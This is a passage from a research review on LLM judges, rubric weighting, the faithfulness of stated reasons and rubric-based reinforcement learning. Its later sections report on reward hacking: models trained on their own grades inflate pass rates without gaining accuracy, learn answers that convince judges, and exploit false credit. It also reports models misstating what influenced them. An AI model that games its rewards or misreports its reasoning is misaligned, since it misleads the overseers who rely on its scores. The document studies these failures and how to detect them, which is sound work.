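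A judge can also follow the rule and still name a winner that the rule shouldn't allow, because it scored the criteria differently from human raters. On 23 MultiPref pairs, four human raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness favored different responses. Pan and colleagues told four reasoning judges to defer whenever the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid replies, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. All of those verdicts followed from the judge's own criterion scores, which showed no conflict.

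### How well criterion scores account for the verdict

A conflict may disappear because of the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the score on every criterion. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found this effect when a judge gave all its sub-scores in one reply. Asking about each dimension in a separate call halved the effect. A judge that decides on a verdict first and then chooses scores to match would pass any check that the verdict follows from the scores, even though it didn't use them to reach the verdict.

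This complicates the most direct measurement of the link. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges compare answers from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Each judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict in the same reply. Feuer and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts the verdict from the five scores:

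verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error

They define "schematic adherence" as the share of variation in the verdicts that the equation explains, and they also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without reasoning, it was about 60% for QwQ-32B and 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, and reasoning reduced these to 51.9% and 70.8%. These are old models, and the newer judges that Pan and colleagues tested on MultiPref never contradicted their own scores when they had an explicit rule.

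*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) goes too far in treating the unexplained share as implicit bias from outside the rubric. The prompt asked the judges to consider how much each criterion should count in the subject at hand, so the right weights could differ between a coding question and a request for a poem. With one set of weights for all questions, that legitimate adjustment would be part of the unexplained share. Random variation in the verdicts would also add to it.

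A judge's scores on the criteria can predict its verdict very well even if it isn't applying the criteria faithfully, because the scores may all repeat one overall impression. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria, which suggests that the judges barely distinguished them. The judges did distinguish conciseness from the other criteria, but they largely ignored it in the verdict.

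In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the halo problem by asking about each attribute in a separate call. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. A judge's attribute judgments predicted its overall choice about 82% of the time.

The judges mostly agreed about the attributes, even when they disagreed about the winner. Among the 19 judges without a severe position bias, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on an average of 85.9% of attribute comparisons, counting only those on which each judge was consistent in both orders. Agreement was lower on some important qualities, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). But when two judges agreed on every attribute that Cao and colleagues could compare (at least 20), they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

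Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how judges weight the criteria. Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data and got nearly the same result, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99. Different judges' weights had an average correlation of only 0.61. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. This is some of the best evidence that a judge has lasting priorities of its own, but it concerns average weights over thousands of pairs. A judge's weights could shift from one pair to the next while their average stayed the same.

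Naming the criteria in a prompt doesn't determine how much weight a model gives each one. When Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B a rubric with the six attributes that best predicted the reference verdicts, its accuracy rose, but its fitted weights moved further from those the reference verdicts implied.

### Reliability coefficients

Feuer and colleagues also reported Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that exam designers use to check whether the items in a test measure the same thing. It was about 0.90 or higher for completeness, correctness and style. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows why such a figure should not be read as a measure of the judge's quality.

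In that study, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten elements. KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for Haiku's labels and 0.5231 for the correct labels. A perfect judge would therefore score about the same as Haiku on these answers, so a KR-20 of 0.52 doesn't show that a judge is mediocre.

KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge's errors can also raise KR-20 if the judge scores the same answers too high on one element after another, because those errors look like consistency.

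Feuer and colleagues compared their judges on the same benchmark, so a difference in the answers can't explain why one judge had a higher alpha than another. But the judge with the higher alpha could still be the less accurate one. Choi and colleagues, who applied item response theory to judging prompts, took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Like alpha, reliability depends on which texts the model scored.

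A judge can give consistent verdicts over repeated runs and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found two that had both a test–retest reliability above 0.95 and a severe position bias.

A report can be much more useful if even part of the data has correct labels. The paper on test theory recommends reporting any coefficient alongside its value on the correct labels, and giving the two error rates separately. Haiku gave credit for 10.4% of the absent elements and missed 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite.

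### Whether stated reasons do any work

Judges usually give reasons with their verdicts, and a reason might reveal the trade-off that the rubric left out, but only if it is connected to the decision. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels attached to summaries and found that judges often produced explanations that fit the new labels. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reasoning can also omit something that influenced the verdict, as may have happened with the stated consequences in *Context Over Content*.

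When a model rejects an option because information is missing, adding that information provides a sharper test. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models that answered factual questions by choosing between short profiles. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose one film and ruled out another, *The Hole in the Wall*, because its profile didn't mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, but kept its original choice when the added sentence was about a Chilean football season.

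Across 387 such cases with three models, the missing fact made the model switch to the rejected option more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. Among cases where only one of the two sentences caused a switch, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The result remained significant after correction for twelve tests (p = 0.021) and when any one model was left out.

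The finding is still fragile. The same comparison showed no significant effect in three other models, or in the original three when they had six options instead of four. The clearest effect came from an irrelevant sentence, which moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than to one it hadn't mentioned (p = 0.0008). The named option may already have been the model's second choice, so that any change could push it into first place. Rastogi could test this explanation in only one model and found no support for it, but only nine cases were informative.

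Rastogi also measured the probability that the model gave to each option when it had to reply with a single letter. These probabilities agreed with the written choices on whether the missing fact mattered more than an irrelevant sentence, but showed the opposite effect in four of six comparisons of where the sentence was placed. In the film example, the probability of *The Hole in the Wall* rose from 0.055 to 0.079 with the missing fact and to 0.089 with the football sentence, although only the missing fact changed the written choice. Testers could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which measure they used. Three possible explanations for such disagreements found no support.

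About 32% of the specific rejections said a profile lacked something it actually contained. This finding may matter more to anyone who reads explanations, because such a reason is false whether or not it influenced the choice. The models were choosing between profiles, not grading against a rubric, but the method would carry over easily to grading. If a judge marks an essay down for citing no source, the tester can add a source to one copy and an irrelevant sentence to another, then have the judge grade both.

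Another approach is to ask the model what influences it and then test whether its answer is right. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compared 18 models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, safety and fairness, so the study is only indirect evidence about grading. In one case, a short misleading statement in the prompt changed GPT-5.5's answer to a sum in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, although both models had predicted that it wouldn't.

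In another example from Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 solved a word problem whose prompt also told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. When asked which part of the prompt had most affected its answer, Opus named that instruction. But it had ignored the instruction every time, and removing it changed none of five answers, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five. A model asked what decided a grade it gave could likewise name the most striking criterion instead of the one that most affected the grade.

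Zeng and colleagues score each model by how far it beats a simple rule based only on how the model usually behaves. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average, +0.147. That is further from perfect than it should be, but a model cannot reach the nominal maximum of +1 where the simple rule already does well. If the rule scores 0.7, a model can beat it by at most 0.3.

The models also had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. After training on the task, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself could. A judge's account of how it weights its criteria may therefore be no more accurate than another model's guess, so estimating those weights from its verdicts, as Cao and colleagues did, is safer than asking the judge for them.

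### Declaring weights, estimating them or asking a person

A developer who needs a winner when criteria conflict can set their weights in advance, as exams do when they print the marks for each part of a question. Lin says an exam records a judgment that someone has already made. A program can then compute the verdict from the criterion scores, so the judge can't add its own trade-off. But the declared weights may not be the ones users have in mind.

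Pan and colleagues measured the cost of this with HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI responses on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. No model judged anything, so an error means that the declared weights gave a different winner from the one the same person chose. Declared weights cost little at first and more as they settle closer cases:

| How the winner follows | Comparisons | Share of all 30,425 | Errors |
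|---|---|---|---|
| Better on some criterion, worse on none | 23,732 | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Added by weights anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 | 756 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Added by exactly equal weights | 2,222 | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| Still undecided | 3,715 | 12.2% | – |

The error rates exclude comparisons that the person called a tie, and the figures for equal weights come from subtracting the published totals. The second row covers conflicts in which three criteria favour one answer and one favours the other. The three always outweigh the one, because a single criterion can have a weight of at most 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the others. When two criteria oppose one and the fourth is tied, each side can have a total weight of 0.4, so we can't tell which answer should win without more exact weights.

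Declared weights can also protect a criterion. Pan and colleagues tried a version in which trust, ethics and safety could count for up to 0.55. It left 238 of the 756 conflicts undecided, in all of which safety alone opposed the other three criteria. Leaving these undecided removed half of the 28 errors in that row.

When nobody can specify the weights for a rubric's criteria, a model can estimate them. These weights are only the model's opinion about the trade-off, but they are written down. Yang and colleagues had a model compare criteria two at a time, which improved accuracy over equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on six benchmarks. A rubric with ten criteria needs 90 comparisons, and another 90 if the method has to revise contradictory ones, but the resulting weights can be used for all answers to the same question. The method applies the same ratio whenever one criterion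 is judged more important than another, so it can't distinguish a slightly more important criterion from a vital one. Yang and colleagues also warn that the model may lack the knowledge to rank criteria in specialist fields such as medicine.

Cao and colleagues instead estimated weights from reference verdicts. This raised average agreement with held-out verdicts from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. On all four models they compared, the method beat retraining the judge when given 256 labelled pairs from each source. The weights reflect the labellers' preferences. Longer answers tended to win in one of the datasets and lose in another, so weights from the first would be wrong for the second.

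Weights can also be inferred from a few of one person's own choices. Pan and colleagues used up to four conflicts from each of 80 MultiPref raters and kept every weighting that fitted them. This settled 110 more of 4,847 comparisons, but where there was a clear human winner, 15.1% of the new verdicts were wrong. No fixed set of weights could reproduce the choices of two raters, or of four raters when up to eight conflicts were used, so some people's preferences apparently don't fit a weighted average.

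Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, weight each criterion by how certain the judge is about it. They ask the judge about each criterion in six wordings and compare the level of agreement with about 2,000 labelled examples. This can reduce the influence of unreliable scores, but it doesn't settle trade-offs between criteria, because the judge can be certain about a criterion that matters little. Format is often easier to check than factual accuracy, so the method could shift weight from accuracy to format. The weights also depend on the answer, so two answers to the same question can face different standards.

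The remaining option is to send undecided cases to a person. In HUMAINE, the 2,222 comparisons that only equal weights could settle made up 8.3% of the equal-weight verdicts but contained 54% of the errors. Reviewing them is therefore an efficient use of time, though a statistical model trained to predict errors chose cases about as well. The reviews would still take about 370 hours, at the roughly ten minutes researchers needed for a close pair in the SAGE study, and would correct at most 263 errors.

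The choice of reviewer matters too. When Pan, Xia and colleagues replaced a MultiPref rater's own criterion scores with the average of three other raters' scores, disagreement with that rater's overall verdict rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. Some of that gap may come from a halo effect, in which people adjust their criterion scores to fit the answer they prefer. But a reviewer whose views differ from the intended user's could settle a conflict and still pick the answer the user would have rejected.

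## Using a model's own judgment as a training reward

A person can settle a few disputed verdicts, but training needs far too many verdicts for a person to check. In one of the medical training runs described below, a judge graded about a million answers. Each verdict also changes the model slightly, which affects the answers the judge grades next. A small quirk in the judge's grading can therefore produce a consistent pattern in the model's answers within a few hundred steps. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

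### How a verdict changes the model

Most of the studies in this section use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16, and a judge scores each one. The training program then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

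Training makes answers like those with a positive advantage more likely and answers like those with a negative advantage less likely. The process then repeats with new prompts and the slightly changed model.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and the rubric gives accuracy three times the weight of brevity. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
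| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Answer C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Answer D | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The average is 0.50, so training should encourage A and B and discourage C and D. Here is how far each answer lands above or below the group's average with four different judges:

| Judge | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rubric correctly | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
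| Adds 0.10 to every score | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Misses D's mistakes and gives it 0.8 for accuracy | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| Scores each answer only on its stronger criterion | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

If a judge is equally lenient toward every answer, the leniency cancels out, because it raises each score and the average by the same amount. It is harmful only when scores reach the top of the scale. A judge that added 0.40 would give both A and B the maximum score of 1, and the model could no longer learn that A is better. If a pass-or-fail judge passes all four answers, the model learns nothing from the group.

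Random errors raise some scores and lower others, so they mostly average out over many groups. They still slow learning, because the model needs more examples to find the same direction.

The judges in the last two rows change what the model learns by encouraging D, which is entirely wrong, and discouraging B. More training makes this worse because their errors are in the same direction every time.

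Some of the biases in earlier sections therefore matter less here than others. If a model adds a fixed bonus to its own answers, the bonus cancels out, because the model wrote every answer in the group. Models' inflated ratings of their own faulty code don't cancel out, because the inflation is larger for broken patches than for working ones. A stricter draft of a rubric does harm only if some answers in the group are graded with a different draft.

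Errors about the best answers do the most damage, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

With β = 0.1, training raises the probability of an answer that scores 1.0 by a factor of 148 relative to one that scores 0.5 (e⁵ ≈ 148). The trained model mostly writes answers that the judge scores near the top, so the judge has to be right about those. In their calculations, a judge that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly still came close to the ideal result at moderate amounts of training. They assume that the judge's mistakes change which answers get which scores, but not the overall distribution of scores.

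### Who judges, and who writes the criteria

The judge can be a separate model that doesn't change during training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built one called DeepSeek-GRM. It reads a question and all the candidate answers, writes a set of principles for judging them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The same principles apply to every answer, but the judge could still choose principles that favour a particular one.

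Principles that a model wrote for itself helped inconsistently. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed (76.1% without them and 75.9% with them), but Gemma 2 27B's rose from 59.1% to 64.0%. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, the figures rose to 77.8% and 68.0%. They therefore trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, on pairs and groups of answers in which the best answer was already known. The judge received +1 if it gave that answer the highest score and −1 otherwise, so training favored principles that led to verdicts matching outside preferences. Once trained, the judge can write up to 32 sets of principles and add up the resulting scores, which should average out much of the variation between sets.

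In a second arrangement, the model in training grades its own answers. Kimi K2, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, does this for work such as research reports. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* page contrasts such work with mathematics and competition programming, where a program can check the result. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first taught the model to judge using existing preference data. Another copy of K2 then compared pairs of the model's answers against three rubrics that Moonshot had written. DigitalOcean's summary lists clarity, conversational fluency and objective interaction among the core values, along with fixed rules such as not opening with praise. K2's verdicts therefore relied on criteria and examples of good judgment that people had supplied.

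*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, has the model compare its own attempts in pairs. Each attempt gets 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, averaged over its comparisons with the other attempts. If the two verdicts on a pair always add up to 1, the group's average is always 0.5, so lenient judging can't raise it. If the model judges three attempts and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, all three get the same reward and the model learns nothing about which is best. *AudioRSI* adds this reward to one for getting the final answer right, which limits how much a mistaken preference can reduce the model's accuracy.

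A developer can also freeze a copy of the model before training and use it as the judge, as *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) does in one of its comparisons. The frozen copy's standard can't drift, but the copy keeps the blind spots the model had at the start and doesn't improve as the model does.

Training a model on its own grades without an outside check can fail quickly. In an experiment from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma 3 12B answered school mathematics problems and was trained on its own verdicts on those answers. In three of five runs, the share of answers it passed rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. The other two runs showed no such rise, so chance can determine whether the same set-up fails. Accuracy was low from the start, so there were many wrong answers for the model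 to pass.

### When the model writes its own rubric

The model in *Think-with-Rubrics* writes a rubric for the task, then an answer that should satisfy it. It doesn't grade itself. A separate verifier with eight billion parameters checks the answer against the model's rubric and against a reference rubric from an existing dataset. The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.3 × (score on the reference rubric) + 0.5 × (score on the model's own rubric) + 0.2 × (format score)

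The format score is 1 for a readable reply with ten criteria and falls to 0 at five or fifteen. It is meant to stop the model from raising its reward by writing a few easy criteria. When the researchers removed the part of the score that depends on the number of criteria, the rubrics for one set of open-ended tasks shrank from 8.3 criteria to 4.5 on average, and the model's score on those tasks fell from 50.1% to 45.6%.

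Counting the criteria doesn't stop the model from making them easier. If an answer meets 90% of the model's own criteria and the model loosens them until it meets them all, the reward rises by 0.05. To gain as much from the reference rubric, the answer would have to meet another 17% of that rubric's criteria. Each of the eight attempts in a group also has its own rubric, so this part of the reward compares answers scored by different standards, as with the last judge in the example above. Only the reference rubric is the same for all eight.

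The results only partly fit this concern. On three instruction-following tests, training on the model's own rubrics alone gave an average score of 57.2%, compared with 56.8% for the reference rubrics alone and 57.9% for both. *Think-with-Rubrics* takes this as evidence that a model can improve itself in this way. But on the open-ended tasks, the model's own rubrics alone did worse than the reference rubrics alone (43.0% against 47.8%). The model also wrote worse rubrics after training on its own alone. When another model used them to judge answers, its accuracy fell from 71.7% before this stage of training to 68.1%, while training on the reference rubrics alone raised it to 74.6%.

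The paper attributes the gains to the model learning to follow its own rubrics by training on them. The model's score on those rubrics rose by an average of 12.7 points, but it rose by 12.4 points when the model trained on the reference rubrics alone, so the explanation adds little. The best results came after about 90 training steps, whereas in the studies below, the damage from a flawed reward mostly appeared after 200 or more.

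### When the judge makes mistakes

A rising reward can be misleading because the judge credits an answer for things it doesn't contain, or because the rubric leaves out things that matter. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in four runs, using medical or science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept all other settings the same. Each question had its own rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's must come from the judges.

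Before training, the weak judge went against the panel's majority by crediting 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria. The strong judge did so for 4.8% and 5.5%.

Mahmoud and colleagues then measured how much of what the model learned was false credit. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

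With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. The rates for larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% with the weak medical judge and rose by about 25 points.

Part of the rise may come from the judge's random errors rather than growing exploitation. As a model stops improving, it satisfies fewer new criteria, so these errors make up a larger share of the new credits even if their number stays the same. The weak judge's reward is better evidence of exploitation, because it kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost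 a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and roughly held it.

The panel is also an imperfect reference. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with human experts, its members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80 and the weak judge about 75. An expert might have allowed some of the credits that the panel rejected.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required items. In 35%, it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria should help with either judge.

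*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the second kind of error. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that satisfied a criterion from 1,000 answers, and the training judges scored them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Deleting irrelevant general remarks instead left 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits in place, so the judges detected the missing content only some of the time. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the judge gave credit to an answer that said only that guidelines vary by region. Because advantages are relative to the group, a single false credit can make training encourage an answer it should discourage.

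### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel judges compare the original model with the model trained with the strong medical judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

Scoring without the rubric on a seven-point scale, the judges rated the answers 1.07 points higher for completeness after training, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for concision. The answers also became 2.8 times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things that an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a list, and less than 9% to accuracy checks or things to avoid. The share of criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6%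 to 42.5% for the things to include and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the rest. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet rerun the training with more weight on errors and padding. One would expect this pattern, though, because a rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way to be wrong or long-winded.

The two results also show that the same judges applied different standards depending on their instructions. The models and answers were the same in both comparisons. On 304 of 432 prompts, a majority of the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the original model without it. The rubric gave concision almost no weight, while the judges gave it considerable weight when left to decide for themselves. A judge should follow a rubric it is given, so this differs somewhat from the instability described in earlier sections. But "the judge prefers the trained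 model" has no clear meaning unless the standard is also stated, and training had optimised for a standard that the judges didn't apply without the rubric.

It is less clear that the standard without the rubric is the right one. The prompt for that comparison was far from neutral. It included instructions to score five qualities, pay special attention to false claims, and score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions closely match how the trained model had gone wrong, so the 78.4% may overstate how often a judge with no guidance would prefer the original. I trust the direction of the result more than its size, because the number of incorrect claims also rose during training. A comparison by physicians would settle which answers are better.

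Overall quality on medical questions fell by 0.95 points after training with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 with the weak judge. On science questions, it fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one. Even in the best case, the trained science model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judges had no rubric.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step. For example, a model might satisfy the criterion "well organised" on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy summary. If that criterion counts only some of the time, this trick is rewarded less reliably. The researchers score all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria so that the scores are comparable.

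They trained models with up to eight billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. These are its scores for the largest model:

| | Best score during training | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
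| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, stopping full-rubric training at its best point would have given a score of 67.5%, ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when no second judge is available to find that point. With the full rubric, every late science answer also reached the length limit, so some of the decline may come from answers that were cut off. Each condition had only one training run.

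Randomly leaving out criteria has less effect when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved Sonnet's scores in both subjects and at every model size. An existing method does the reverse, giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. It scored 27.0% on the medical questions, below training with the full rubric.

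### Revising the rubric during training

Fan and Yoon address false credit and vague criteria together. Their judge gives each criterion separate scores for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model fails most often, and a model may propose clearer wording for a criterion, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

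Two safeguards limit drift. A revision has to bring the judge's scores closer to those of a reference panel on answers set aside for this purpose, and a separate review has to confirm that the meaning of the original requirement hasn't changed. Between 30% and 61% of the criteria changed at least once, depending on the dataset.

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research with known answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three models. The larger gap reflects GRPO's poor result with one of the models more than the benefit of revising rubrics. MetaRubric beat the best of three other training algorithms, none of which revised rubrics, by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each setting was run only once, so this smaller lead could be due to chance.

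Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-4B again from the start using only the final revised rubric. Its score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 8.83 to 9.04, which is 5% of the gain from the full method, which reached 13.02. The original rubric did better, reaching 10.56 with ordinary GRPO. The final rubric seems to have suited the mistakes of a partly trained model, and it was a poor guide for a new one. A developer therefore can't assume that a revised rubric is a better general description of a good answer.

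### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for the weaknesses in advance. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, much like the attacks in ImpossibleRubrics. If a second model confirms the flaw, a third rewrites the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In their simplest example, the rubric asks only for the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but says it is in Asia gets full marks until a criterion for the location is added.

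The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The repaired rubrics weren't noticeably longer, so the gain came from better criteria. Accuracy was only 71.7% when a model described possible flaws without writing out a flawed answer.

The repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after training, including all those that corrected for the length or style of the answers. Some leads were small. With Qwen3-4B, the win rate adjusted for length was 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the next best rubrics and 40.0% before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the training judge with an independent judge over the course of training, so their evidence on reward hacking is indirect. They also point out that if the model that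 confirms the flaws makes a mistake, the mistake can end up in the rubric.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead have GPT-4.1 improve the rubric by finding what separates the two highest-scoring answers and adding it. On health questions, training with the original rubrics gave a win rate of 21.7% against a stronger model. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, one pair of very good answers to 26.5%, and four varied pairs of very good answers to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so these figures mainly show that the training followed its preferences more closely. The score on HealthBench also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

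These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their gains can't be ranked. A developer could also combine the methods by repairing a rubric before training and then dropping criteria at random during training.

### A fixed standard or a changing one

A rubric that stays the same throughout training gives the model time to find its weaknesses. It also becomes less informative, because eventually all the answers meet its criteria and their remaining differences go unscored. Changing the rubric can fix both problems, but someone or something has to choose the changes, and the obvious basis for choosing is the model's own answers. A rubric revised to fit those answers can end up rewarding whatever the model already does.

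The risk is greatest when the judge and the model change together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two can come to rely on the same shortcuts if nothing outside the loop corrects them, and it cites a system that couldn't develop a reliable internal judge without human preference data. When a model grades itself, the judge changes with the model even if nobody trains it to judge, because the same parameters produce the answers and the verdicts.

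A changing standard is kept from drifting by some part that the model can't influence. In MetaRubric, that part is the meaning of the original criteria and the held-out judgments, and in Think-with-Rubrics it is the reference rubric. Rubric Dropout changes only which criteria count at a given step, not their content, so its standard can't drift, but it also can't add a missing criterion.

Scores from before and after a change to the rubric aren't comparable. To tell whether the model has improved or the standard has become easier, the developer needs a second rubric that stays fixed and is used only for measurement.

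### What to check during training

Testing the judge before training isn't enough, because the model will start to write answers that weren't in the test. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that a reward has to be checked on the answers the model produces as it trains. It is especially important to check whether the judge can still tell apart different answers to the same question.

The most useful routine check is to have a judge from another model family grade a sample of current answers with the same rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it is affordable as a check every 20 steps but not for grading every answer. The warning sign is that the training judge's scores keep rising while the other judge's level off or fall. The size of the gap at any one time means little, because one judge may simply be stricter.

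Checking with a second judge can miss errors that both judges make. In the experiment with Gemma, a Qwen judge accepted about 35% of the wrong answers before training. It also rechecked two runs with inflated scores, and accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers after training. The model had learned to write wrong answers that convinced judges in general. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* got much better results from a verifier that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and then compared the two. That verifier accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers. Using it as the reward kept the pass rate in line with accuracy, though it didn't clearly raise accuracy in the one round reported. The method only works for questions with a definite answer, so some of those are worth including in the evaluation even when the training is about essays or advice.

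Neither of these checks finds a gap in the rubric if the judges are still using it. To find one, a judge has to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, in both orders and without the rubric. The first prompt should ask only which answer is better, and a second can ask about accuracy, length and relevance. If the judge prefers the original model's answers, its reasons may suggest missing criteria, but people should read some of the pairs before adding criteria to the rubric.

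Simple counts can help locate problems by showing whether answers are getting longer, whether self-written rubrics have fewer criteria, and whether answers all begin the same way. Deleting the relevant passage from a sample of credited answers and grading them again shows whether the judge's credit depends on that passage.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measured the probability the same model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the signal reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's best score, whereas the weak judge's reward was still at or near its highest when training ended. But the signal measures how well the model follows the rubric, so it would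 miss the fall in quality that appeared only when the judges scored answers without one.

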